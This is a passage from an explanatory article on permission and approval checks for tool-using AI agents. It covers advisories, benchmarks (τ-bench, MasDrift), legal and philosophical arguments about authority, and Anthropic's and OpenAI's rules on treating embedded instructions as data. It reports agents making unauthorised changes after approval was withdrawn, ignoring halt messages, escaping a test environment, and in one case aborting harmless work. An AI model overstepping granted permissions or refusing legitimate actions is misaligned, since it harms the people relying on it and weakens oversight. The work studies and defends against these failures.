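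In the other twelve cases, nothing changed between the approval and the action. OpenClaw accepted an approval to transfer a file on one machine as permission to do so on another. When a user approved an exact version, Claude Code could instead install the newest code from a branch with the same name. A later check would have helped in these twelve cases only if it also compared the request with the approval in full. In this sample, tying the approval to the exact effect mattered more often than the timing of the check.

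The sample can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro classified them himself. But he found the same timing problem in other products. LangChain's approval component and the software kit of OpenHands, a coding agent, both run an approved call without rechecking the approval or the outside world.

### Whether agents notice

An agent that kept checking its own permission would make some of this unnecessary. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that involved changing records held by local services. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval, and the conditions it was given under, still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the record's owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal, while in others it received a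 factual notice or had a tool for checking the current status. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change, out of 36 unless stated.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

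Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused some of its runs under a rule against cyber misuse.

The high numbers without a signal are partly a result of the test's design. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent could not discover the change, so completing the task would necessarily be unauthorised. In the other 14, its ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. The status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet.

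A notice worked very well for the three strongest models, so telling an agent that permission has been withdrawn is worthwhile, but the notice has to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice condition, it sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. Leaving the decision to the model can also block legitimate work. In a separate test, models saw an explicit flag when evidence was out of date and had to commit or abort. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 flagged actions, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones, citing a recheck that the test didn't allow.

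LangChain pauses when the model requests a write, waits for a person's approval, and then runs the write without calling the model again, so the model can't detect changes made during the pause. In 23 runs where something relevant changed during that time, LangChain applied all 28 waiting writes without authority. In the matching runs with Santos-Grueiro's check installed, none of the 28 went through.

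Task scores can hide such failures. He also took three customer-service tasks from the original τ-bench and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Four of the five models still made the change in all three tasks. They received full marks because the benchmark only compares the final database with the expected one.

### The coding tasks

In a longer task, Santos-Grueiro had agents in OpenHands fix two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library. Each agent edited the code, ran tests, made a commit and published it. In some runs, the release service revoked permission to publish to production, without notice, after the agent had read the approval. The release instructions included a status command and a fallback, which was to publish to staging, a trial environment with its own grant, if production approval was lost.

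When the release service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs where permission had been revoked. Their code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked permission in the same operation as the publication, it blocked all 12 publications in runs where permission had been revoked and allowed all 12 in runs where it had not. After being refused, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one.

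The split between 12 and zero was predictable, since one service checked the grant and the other didn't. The agents' behaviour is more informative. None of them used the status command before first trying to publish, although the instructions named it. Once refused, nearly all took the permitted alternative, so the refusal blocked the production release but not the whole task. The two smaller models' results are weak evidence either way, because those models published in only 2 of 32 runs and mostly ran into errors or limits.

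### When approvals and payments live in different systems

A single database can lock an approval and a payment together. Mara's approvals, however, may sit in one service and the payments in another, and a lock in the payment service doesn't stop her from withdrawing approval in the other. Santos-Grueiro compared several ways to handle this in 300 runs, using a ticket service and a separate approval service:

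| What the system checks | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | change applied | change applied |
| That the ticket is unchanged, in the same step as the write | change applied | change applied |
| Approval and ticket, shortly before the write | refused | change applied |
| Approval, exchanged for a single-use reservation | refused | refused |

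The reservation works as follows:

1. The approval service confirms that a complete justification exists for the payment.
2. It issues a reservation for that exact payment, with an expiry time and a number that works only once.
3. The payment service checks the reservation, marks it as used and makes the payment in one step.

This moves the authority to the point of payment, but a small gap remains. In the runs above, the approver always withdrew before the approval service issued the reservation. If Mara withdraws afterwards, the reservation stays valid until it expires. If the reservation lasts for τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued. Suppose the service issues a ten-second reservation at 16:09:58 and Mara withdraws at 16:10:00. The payment can still go out until 16:10:08, plus the clock error, but a payment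 at 16:12 would fail. To avoid misleading Mara, the withdrawal screen would need to state that the payment can still go out during those eight seconds.

Shorter reservations narrow the gap but may expire before the payment service can use them. In tests on machines in one data centre, when each attempt concerned a different record, about 96% finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. Services further apart would need longer lifetimes. When 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, whatever the lifetime, because its write changed the version the others had relied on.

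The complete exchange took 47 to 57 milliseconds, about as long as Uchibeke's check. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's program for selecting a complete justification, added less than one millisecond on average compared with a simpler program that checked the same evidence. Having any check at all adds closer to the full 50 milliseconds, a delay that hardly matters for an invoice.

A careless choice of premises can cause more trouble than the delay. In nine of the test cases, something harmless changed, such as a comment on the ticket. The check allowed all nine actions when the version number covered only facts relevant to the action, but refused all nine when it covered everything in the service. Mara's version number should therefore change when the supplier's bank account changes, but not when a colleague adds a note.

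### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties of his model in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. The central result is that, in any sequence of events, every effect that goes through the check had a valid justification at the moment it happened. It depends on these assumptions:

- The policy lists every fact that matters. If it omits the supplier's bank account, a new account goes unnoticed.
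- The services that issue evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier. Each justification must carry the version that was current when the approver gave the grant.
- Every protected action passes through the check. If the agent can also pay through the bank's website, the proof doesn't cover those payments.
- The check and the action form one indivisible step.
- With reservations, the clocks agree to within a known margin.

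Santos-Grueiro supports several of these assumptions with counterexamples in which dropping the assumption lets an unauthorised effect through. The proofs cover the model, not the Python programs that implement it, and they leave out crashes and policy changes. His two prototypes with separate services also do not meet the honesty condition. In one, the justification includes the version the agent saw, but the tests set that version equal to the approved one.

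*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) provides outside evidence on the first assumption. Shu built a similar check and changed the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions after they were approved, which made 4,403 of them invalid. Checking only at approval let all 4,403 through. Comparing only the action at the end let 60.5% of the invalid actions through, and comparing only the authority let 39.0% through. Comparing both stopped every invalid action and allowed all 5,899 valid ones.

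Shu then tested his check on 2,560 attacks that other researchers had written for their own system, *CONTINUITY* (2026). His check let 25% of the harmful effects through, his reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's check let 44.5% through, and *CONTINUITY* let none through. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and receiving service, and that the attacks test additional properties, such as where data came from. Both points are fair, and they fit Shu's explanation that a check can't enforce a condition it doesn't represent.

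Many of these attacks happen between approval and the final check. Suppose Mara approves a payment, and a program that formats it for the bank then swaps the account number. If the system issues its final permit for the formatted payment, the permit will match the payment even though Mara never approved that account number. In *CONTINUITY*'s tests, a system that checked the original request and the final action, but not the link between them, let 65.6% of the attacks succeed.

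### Budgets that run out while Mara is deciding

An approval can also lapse because other payments have used up the money. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, tested this with 256 transfers competing for a budget that could cover 50. A Cedar policy that received the running total with each request let about 81 through because many requests carried the same outdated total. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, which ties each decision to the transfer that follows it, let exactly 50 through.

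Waiting for a person's approval leaves more time for the budget to change. Suppose the agent has spent 15,500 euros of its 20,000-euro budget this week, and invoice 4516, for 3,200 euros, is waiting for Mara's sign-off. While she reads it, the agent pays another invoice for 2,400 euros. If the system rechecks the budget when she signs, it has to refuse the payment she has just approved, because the total would come to 21,100 euros. If it had set aside 3,200 euros when it asked her, it would have refused the other invoice instead.

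Peng and Wu compared these two methods in a workload designed to produce such conflicts. With rechecking, every pending approval became invalid before the answer arrived, while setting the money aside prevented this in every case. But setting money aside slowed unrelated transfers when the system was busy. With 64 teams at work, 12.4% of those transfers finished during the one-second wait, compared with 18.0% with rechecking. For Mara's handful of approvals a week, setting the money aside seems clearly better, provided that her requests expire if she never answers them.

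MasuGate's guarantee applies inside a database that holds both the budget and the transfers. Peng and Wu leave effects in outside systems, such as a bank, to later work. They suggest reserving the budget before sending the order, giving the order an identifier that prevents a second payment, and settling the reservation once the bank confirms the outcome.

### Stopping a task that is already running

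Mara may want to withdraw a whole task, not just one approval. Asking the agent to stop is unreliable, at least with older models. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent agents a halt message in the middle of a server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. When the message arrived in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but finished the job anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. A program outside the model, set to end the run when it detected the message, did so 120 times out of 120.

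Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks and found that effects could still occur after a run had been cancelled or had timed out. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which the program checks for a stop before every tool call and withdraws any approval requests still open. If the program checks only once per step, another tool can start between the stop and the next check. If the requests stay open, Mara or a colleague might approve a payment for a task that no longer exists.

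When a user cancels a task, the hardest parts to stop are those outside the agent's own program. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider before the user cancels it. The system confirms the cancellation and revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting down the worker isn't a good solution, because it may also be doing work under someone else's permission.

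Their protocol therefore withdraws one grant at a time:

1. It retires the grant, so that nobody can issue new authority under it.
2. Each provider installs a fence, a rule at the point where effects become final that refuses anything relying on the retired grant.
3. The system accounts for every message that was already on its way between providers.
4. Work that another valid grant also supports may continue, but only after the system has switched it explicitly to that grant.

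In scripted tests, runs that only cancelled the task or only retired the grant still accepted an effect scheduled earlier. The runs that also installed the fence rejected it. These are small tests of Zhu and Wang's own design, but they illustrate why withdrawing permission has to reach every place where an effect can become final.

The protocol reports a withdrawal as complete only when it can account for everything. If it finds live work, it reports the withdrawal as incomplete, and if evidence is missing, it reports the result as indeterminate. A timeout never counts as success. Some providers offer no way to inspect or block what is waiting in their queues, so after withdrawing a task that used one of them, Mara would have to assume that a payment could still go out.

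## Why a suggestion from another agent is not permission

All the checks described so far need a way to tell which messages grant permission. Suppose Mara has not yet approved anything, and the accounts agent, which has a standing limit of 5,000 euros, receives a message from the reconciliation agent: "Invoice 4471, 18,400 euros, is verified. Release it." The reconciliation agent has compared the invoice with the order and the delivery note, which Mara has not done. Even if it is right about 99 invoices in 100, its message does not give the accounts agent permission to pay.

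The argument that it doesn't amount to permission has four premises:

1. A consequential action needs permission from someone entitled to give it.
2. That entitlement comes from a right over whatever the action affects, or from appointment by whoever holds the right. Knowledge doesn't confer it, and neither does a position in a conversation.
3. A recommendation states that an action would be good. Making one does not exercise the entitlement to permit the action.
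4. An agent without the entitlement can't create it by claiming to have it, by repeating itself or by agreeing with other agents.

It follows that the message leaves Mara's grants as they were. If G is the set of grants that the accounts agent holds, then

permitted(a) = some grant g in G covers a, and the conditions of g hold

The message may change what the accounts agent should believe about the invoice, but it adds nothing to G. A recommendation can still affect which actions are permitted, because Mara can write a grant conditional on a report from another agent.

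### Hohfeld on legal powers

In 1913 the American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations. One of these, which he called a power, is the ability to change someone's legal position by a voluntary act. The owner of a car can sell it, which ends her own rights in the car and creates the buyer's. Someone without this power has what Hohfeld called a disability, and the person whose position they cannot change has an immunity.

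Hohfeld analysed the appointment of agents in these terms. An owner who appoints someone to sell her car gives that person the power to change her legal position. Similarly, Mara's company has given her the power to permit payments of up to 25,000 euros. It has given the reconciliation agent no such power, so no message from that agent, however worded, can make an 18,400-euro payment permissible.

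This is also why a message can be accurate without giving permission. A passer-by may be right that the owner should sell her car for 9,000 euros, but the car remains unsold. If the owner foolishly sells it for 2,000, the sale is still valid. Likewise, if Mara approves a payment that turns out to be a mistake, the accounts agent still had permission to make it.

### Raz on practical and theoretical authority

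In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A doctor is a theoretical authority on a patient's illness. Raz's example of practical authority is an arbitrator to whom two people refer a dispute. The arbitrator considers the reasons on both sides, and the decision then replaces those reasons. The two people would defeat the purpose of arbitration if they treated the decision as just one more reason to weigh.

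The reconciliation agent is a theoretical authority on whether invoice 4471 matches the order, and the accounts agent should normally believe it. Mara has practical authority over the payment. More evidence may settle a disagreement between two experts about the invoice, but if Mara and the reconciliation agent disagree about paying it, Mara's decision settles the matter even if the agent has better evidence. AIRGuard, a safeguard discussed later, similarly distinguishes content that may inform an agent from content that may authorise it.

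### Implied permission and emergencies

People often act rightly without explicit permission. An employee who has to post a parcel buys stamps without asking, and a neighbour who sees smoke may break a window to get in. These cases seem to show that consequential actions don't always need permission.

The stamps are a case of implied permission. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US law on people who act for others, an agent's actual authority includes what the principal's words and conduct imply, and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If one of Mara's listed suppliers bills in Swiss francs, her grant plausibly covers converting the currency, and that permission still comes from her. Her grant can't imply permission to pay invoice 4471, because her limit expressly excludes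 it.

The neighbour, by contrast, does act without permission. American courts have dealt with such cases by separating permission from justification. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm, replacing the ropes as they wore out, and the ship battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court found that the crew had acted prudently, but that the ship's owner still had to pay for the damage. The first premise therefore needs an exception for emergencies, which can sometimes justify an action that nobody permitted, though whoever takes it may then have to pay for the harm.

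The exception should be very narrow for AI agents. An agent often can't verify that an emergency is real, and it can't compensate anyone if it is wrong. Attackers also invent emergencies, and if another agent's report of one were enough to suspend the need for permission, an attacker would only have to include such a report in a message. A company can prepare for real emergencies by granting limited powers in advance. For example, Mara could let the accounts agent freeze outgoing payments when it suspects fraud. The drawback of this rule is that a strict system will sometimes refuse an action Mara would have wanted, because nobody foresaw the emergency and she is asleep.

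### The adviser who knows better

One could use Raz's own theory against the claim that knowledge doesn't confer authority. According to his normal justification thesis, one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the other would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following the first person's directives than by relying on their own judgement. If the accounts agent would make fewer mistakes by obeying the reconciliation agent, the reconciliation agent seems to have authority over it.

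But the accounts agent was never entitled to decide on an 18,400-euro payment by itself, so it can't hand that decision to a better judge. Mara's limit is also among the reasons that apply to it, and obeying would break that limit. The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised a more general objection in a 2010 paper, *Authority and Reasons*. He argued that having good reason to follow an expert's directives doesn't by itself give the expert standing to demand it. For example, an investor who ignores an excellent financial adviser may be foolish but hasn't disobeyed anyone.

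The reconciliation agent may also have less information than "verified" suggests. It can confirm that the documents match, but Mara may know of reasons to hold the payment, such as a dispute over an earlier delivery or a shortage of cash until Thursday.

Suppose, however, that the reconciliation agent would make better payment decisions than Mara. The company then loses money by asking her, and it should consider appointing the agent to approve invoices. An appointment lets the company set a limit and an expiry date and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The argument is only that the agent needs such an appointment, however good it is at its job.

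The second premise needs an addition, because the law can also confer authority. A court can order the company to pay a debt or freeze its account, even though the company never appointed the court.

### When a superior's suggestion is an order

Some suggestions do seem to give permission. Suppose the finance director, who has the authority to approve payments of this size, writes to the accounts agent, "It might be sensible to get 4471 out today." This is phrased as a suggestion, but most employees would take it as an instruction.

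The wording of a message matters less than the sender's authority and intent. The director has the authority to permit the payment and may have done so in polite terms. The reconciliation agent has no such authority, so its message "Release it" is not permission, even though it is phrased as an order.

This reply makes the third premise close to a definition. If "recommendation" means a statement that does not itself permit anything, a recommendation can't be permission. The argument therefore depends mostly on its claims about where entitlement comes from and what can't create it. In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone with authority meant to exercise it when making a remark. People get this wrong, sometimes disastrously. In 1170 four knights heard Henry II rage about Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, and killed him. Henry denied that he had wanted Becket dead.

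Under the *Restatement*, the director's remark gives actual authority if the recipient reasonably concludes, based on it, that the director wants the payment made. A permission check should be stricter. When the system has only a hint that someone wants a consequential action, it should ask them and accept only an explicit answer. The director could answer "Do you approve paying 18,400 euros to this account for invoice 4471?" in a few seconds, whereas a wrong guess could cost the whole sum.

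### Agreement among many agents

Five agents that agree about invoice 4471 provide better evidence than one. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that a majority is right is

10(0.9³)(0.1²) + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

This is an application of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem requires the agents' judgments to be independent, which is a hard condition to meet. If all five agents use the same model and read the same forged delivery note, they may well all make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are right.

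Even with full independence, 99.1% is the probability that they are right about the invoice. It isn't the probability that anyone permitted the payment. If Cᵢ is the set of actions that agent i may permit, and none of the five sets contains this payment, then

(pay, invoice 4471) ∉ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ C₃ ∪ C₄ ∪ C₅

If agreement between agents created permission, an agent could get permission for almost anything by starting four subagents and asking them to agree. Two agents could also authorise each other, each taking the other's confidence as a reason to go ahead, without involving a person entitled to give permission.

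After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary in SC Media, argued that an agent should never be able to grant itself authority for an action on the grounds that the action would help complete its task. If the accounts agent's own judgement that a payment would be useful does not permit the payment, it is hard to see how the same judgement from one or more other agents could.

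Majorities sometimes have authority. A company's board can approve a payment by majority vote because the company's rules allow it to, but the same directors normally can't approve one just by agreeing over lunch. Mara's company could likewise adopt a rule that any three of five checking agents may release an invoice of up to 10,000 euros. The agents' authority would then come from that rule, and the company would have good reason to make sure their errors were independent.

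### Apparent authority

The law sometimes holds people to agreements they never permitted. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. Under the *Restatement*, an agent has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority to act for the principal and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's own words or conduct.

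Suppose a company makes Tom its purchasing manager but privately tells him to spend no more than 10,000 euros per order. Tom then orders printers for 15,000 euros from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. The supplier can probably hold the company to the contract, because the company made Tom appear to have the authority by giving him the job. If Tom had no such job and had only printed a business card claiming it, the supplier could not rely on apparent authority, however convincing the card was.

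So even a rule that protects people who rely on appearances does not let someone acquire authority just by claiming it. Apparent authority also does not make the purchase proper within the company, because Tom still broke his duty to stay within his actual authority. The company can hold him responsible for that.

Suppose the reconciliation agent tells the accounts agent that it speaks for Mara. If nothing else supports this claim, the accounts agent's belief in it traces only to the reconciliation agent. The case is less clear if Mara has passed her approvals through the reconciliation agent for six months, because a human clerk might then reasonably rely on its messages. The clerk's belief would trace to Mara's conduct. A permission check should still refuse. The law protects outsiders partly because they can't see a company's internal limits, but the accounts agent can look them up. If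 Mara wants the reconciliation agent to keep relaying her approvals, she can record that role and its limits in a grant.

The legal comparison isn't exact, because a comment in the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents or principals. Companies can still be liable for what their programs tell outsiders. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not agency law, but Mara's company faces a similar risk. If the accounts agent promises a supplier early payment, the company may face a claim even though nobody permitted the promise. Messages that make commitments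 therefore need a permission check as much as payments do.

### Five messages about invoice 4471

| Message | What it contributes | May the recipient pay 18,400 euros? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation agent: "Verified. Release it." | evidence that the invoice is correct | no |
| Reconciliation agent: "Mara approved it." | evidence that a grant exists | only after confirming the grant at its source |
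| Reconciliation agent: "Delivery confirmed", where Mara has made payment conditional on this | the missing condition | yes, if the other checks pass |
| Accounts agent to its subagent: "Pay it." | an order, limited by the accounts agent's own authority | no |
| Any agent: "Don't pay it yet." | a reason to wait | it may wait without new permission |

The message **"Verified"** doesn't give the accounts agent permission to pay, but the agent can attach the finding to its request, which should help Mara decide faster. The finding may also meet the company's requirement to match each invoice with its order, if the company accepts the reconciliation agent's work for that purpose.

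**"Mara approved it."** This message reports that someone with authority has used it. If the report is true, the grant already exists, and the accounts agent only has to find it. In the logic that Abadi and his colleagues developed for statements of this kind, with R for the reconciliation agent:

R says (Mara says pay) does not imply Mara says pay, unless R speaks for Mara on this matter

An honest agent can easily misreport an approval. Mara may have approved a different invoice, or 1,840 euros instead of 18,400. She may have written "looks fine" about the delivery note. She may have approved the payment subject to a credit note, and an agent summarising the conversation may have left out that condition.

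The accounts agent should therefore look in the approval service, or ask Mara through a channel that the reconciliation agent can't write to. Asking the reconciliation agent whether it is sure only consults the same source again. Suppose one relayed approval in 200 is false and each false approval loses the company the whole payment. For payments of this size, relying on the reports would cost an average of 92 euros per payment, far more than a lookup. The share of false approvals would probably rise once attackers discovered that nobody confirmed the reports.

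The reconciliation agent could also forward an approval that Mara has signed cryptographically. It would then be passing on the grant itself, and its own reliability would hardly matter, because the accounts agent's system could verify the signature before running its usual checks.

Suppose Mara has written, "Pay invoice 4471, 18,400 euros, once the reconciliation agent confirms that the goods have arrived." If the reconciliation agent then reports that they have arrived, the payment is permissible. The philosopher David Enoch described a similar effect in *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011). A grocer who raises the price of milk gives customers a reason to buy less, but only because they already had reasons to save money. Enoch called this triggering a reason. The agent's report similarly triggers the permission Mara already gave, and would not make the payment permissible without it.

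Hohfeld's definition of a power complicates this case, because the reconciliation agent seems to have a small power if it controls whether the report goes out and the report changes what the accounts agent may do. Mara probably gave it that power for this invoice and this amount.

The wording of Mara's condition determines how much authority she gives the reconciliation agent. She has asked it only whether the goods arrived, which is a fact someone can check later. If she had written "pay if the reconciliation agent thinks we should", she would have let it decide whether to pay. In either case, an attacker who controlled the agent could release 18,400 euros, so Mara should choose the agent as carefully as she would choose a person to approve payments.

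The permission check must also confirm that the report comes from the agent Mara named, concerns this invoice and answers her question. "Verified" may mean only that the figures add up, not that the goods arrived.

An orchestrating agent divides a task among subagents and gives them instructions. If the accounts agent starts a subagent to make payments, it becomes that subagent's principal, and its instruction to pay is an order. The subagent should follow an order to pay a 3,200-euro invoice if the accounts agent was allowed to delegate that payment and did so. It should not pay invoice 4471, because the accounts agent lacks the authority to pay it and, under attenuation, can't delegate authority it lacks.

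When the subagent later reports "4471 looks fine, pay it", that report is advice to the accounts agent. In another task, the reconciliation agent may be in charge and the accounts agent may work for it. The system therefore needs to record each agent's principal for each task rather than rely on a permanent ranking of agents.

If another agent says "Don't pay it yet," the accounts agent can follow this advice without new permission, because a grant allows it to pay but doesn't require it to. A false warning also usually causes only a delay, whereas a false report that a payment is safe could cost 18,400 euros.

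Delay can also do harm, though. Suppose Mara has told the accounts agent to pay a supplier by Friday. If any agent could stop the payment, someone could send a false warning every week and keep the supplier from ever being paid. The accounts agent should hold the payment briefly, tell Mara why and let her decide. Some requests to "stop" also call for new actions, such as recalling a transfer, which need separate permission.

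### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products.

Another AI agent may not be a principal. If Claude is negotiating for one person and another agent is negotiating for someone else, Claude should be courteous to that agent but does not have to follow its instructions. Anthropic classes documents, search results and tool call results as "conversational inputs", and tells Claude to treat any instructions inside them as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider the fact that the email contains them when deciding how to act on its principals'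 guidance.

When one Claude model directs others, it acts as the operator or user for each subagent, and whatever the subagents send back is a conversational input. The accounts agent and its payment subagent have the same one-way relationship. Operators also can't give users more trust than they have themselves, a limit much like attenuation. On relayed authority, Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

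Requests for more caution need less scrutiny. Suppose a user's message contains unverified text attributed to the operator. If the text would unlock behaviour that is off by default, Claude should be wary of giving it more than user-level trust. If the text is a request not to curse, Claude can comply, because it would do the same for a user. The same reasoning applies to the warning about invoice 4471, because waiting requires no authority that the sender lacks.

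### What OpenAI tells its models

The 27 October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks instructions by their source. The fixed "root" rules come first, followed by system rules from OpenAI, developers' instructions, users' instructions and default guidelines. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the ranking is meant to settle conflicts between instructions from different sources.

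Tool messages, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. Commands, moral appeals and logical arguments in such content also shouldn't influence how the model interprets higher-ranking instructions. If the reconciliation agent's message reached the accounts agent as a tool result, the same would apply to it.

A developer or user can delegate authority to text that would otherwise have none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer tells a customer service assistant that it may not offer free shipping. The developer also passes on a customer's preferences, with instructions to use them only for style. The preferences include thanking the customer for shopping at Acme and granting any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should add the thanks and refuse the discount, because the developer delegated authority only over style.

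Delegation can also be implicit. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature probably wants it to follow the instructions in the project's README. The model should follow such instructions when the user clearly wants them followed and the risk is low, ignore them when they are clearly unrelated to the task, and ask when the user may want them followed but they could have serious side effects. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state its assumptions prominently.

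Explicit delegation doesn't remove the need for judgement either. In another example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. The page includes directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should ask the user to confirm before doing any of this, since an attacker may have changed the page.

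These rules leave more to the model's judgement than a check that accepts only recorded grants. That seems reasonable for a README file, where the user's request implies permission to follow the project's conventions and a mistake is usually easy to undo. Relying on the model's judgement would be a poor way to authorise an 18,400-euro payment, and under OpenAI's own test the model should ask first. Under the Model Spec, only the original user or developer can approve a change to agreed limits, even when exceeding them seems to be in the user's best interest. Subagents must work within the same limits and respect requests to stop.

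OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the clarification about implicit authority to October 2025. They list further updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to delegation in either. OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values, the first of which is to be faithful to human intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. But OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can override it explicitly. This change may make little practical difference, since users could already agree to wider limits, but it leaves more of the protection against irreversible actions up to the user.

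### The limits of these instructions

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Even a model that followed the documents perfectly would depend on the surrounding software to label messages correctly. In OpenAI's format, the application assigns each message a role, such as "user" or "tool". Developers can also use the user role for any other data they want to give the model. If an agent framework assigns that role to the reconciliation agent's message, the accounts agent may treat advice as an instruction from its user.

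Anthropic likewise makes a party's status as operator or user depend on its role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is. This is compatible with the claim that a position in a conversation doesn't entitle a party to anything, if the role is only evidence of who sent the message. That evidence is good only when the software assigns roles correctly. The role also doesn't establish what the sender may permit. An intern at Mara's company could be the accounts agent's user and give it proper instructions, but have no authority to approve a payment of 18,400 euros.

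## How permission limits fare when agents work together

Even if the software labels every message correctly, Mara's limits protect her only if the agent doing the work receives them. Suppose she tells the accounts agent, "Check this week's invoices and prepare the payments, but don't pay anything until I've looked." The agent divides the job among subagents. If its instructions to a subagent leave out her condition, that subagent may pay an invoice before she has looked, much as one paid invoice 4502.

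In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published MasDrift, a benchmark that measures how often this happens when nobody is attacking the system.

### Tasks with some actions held back

MasDrift has 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each pairs work the user wants done with actions the user has reserved. In one finance task, almost the same as Mara's request, the user wants a team of agents to check pending supplier payments against purchase orders and delivery records, flag anomalies and draft a batch for approval. The agents also have tools to issue the payments, email the suppliers and post to the ledger, but the user has reserved those actions. Tasks average about four required steps and three reserved actions, and 99% of the reserved actions are irreversible.

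Xu and colleagues gave the tasks to three kinds of team:

- **A single agent** receives the whole request and has all the tools.
- **A supervisor tree** has a lead agent that splits up the task and sends briefs down to workers, who use the tools. With one, two or three levels of supervisors, the tree has 3, 7 or 15 agents.
- **A peer network** has two, four or eight agents of equal standing. Any of them can hand the task to any other, up to six times in all, and any can finish it.

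Five set-ups used the same model in every role. In a sixth, GPT-5.6 Sol led a team that otherwise ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. Xu and colleagues counted 90,000 runs in total, with 32,400 using no defence and 28,800 using each of two defences.

The true number of tasks per team seems to be lower than 600. The token total for GPT-5.6 Sol without a defence matches 200 tasks per team, and all its completion and overstep rates are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 tasks. Each combination ran only once, so a 1% rate for that model probably represents two runs.

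These are the averages for the five single-model set-ups without a defence:

| Team | Agents | Completed every required step | Took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer network | 2 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Peer network | 4 | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| Peer network | 8 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| Tree, one level of supervisors | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Tree, two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
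| Tree, three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

No model working alone took a reserved action in more than 1% of tasks. Supervisors helped the same models finish more work, but also made them much more likely to exceed their permissions. The trade-off was especially poor at the third level, which raised completion by only half a percentage point but unauthorised actions by eight.

Depth itself may not be the cause. Each level also added agents, handoffs and tool calls, and Xu and colleagues say they can't separate these effects. The number of agents seems harmless on its own, since the network of eight peers had as many agents doing the work as the deepest tree and hardly ever overstepped. Extra tool calls explain part of the rise, since an average run made about 15 calls with one level of supervisors and 69 with three. But the share of calls that were reserved actions also rose, from about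 1 in 200 to 1 in 90.

The agents' instructions differed too. The single agent's prompt made it responsible for "staying within what the user asked for". The workers' prompt told them to complete their brief end to end and stay within it, which doesn't help if the brief omits the limit. Supervisors also had to send a brief to every agent directly below them, so a four-step task went to eight workers in the deepest tree, whether or not it needed them. A system that started subagents only when it had work for them might do better than 19.8%.

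### How a limit gets lost

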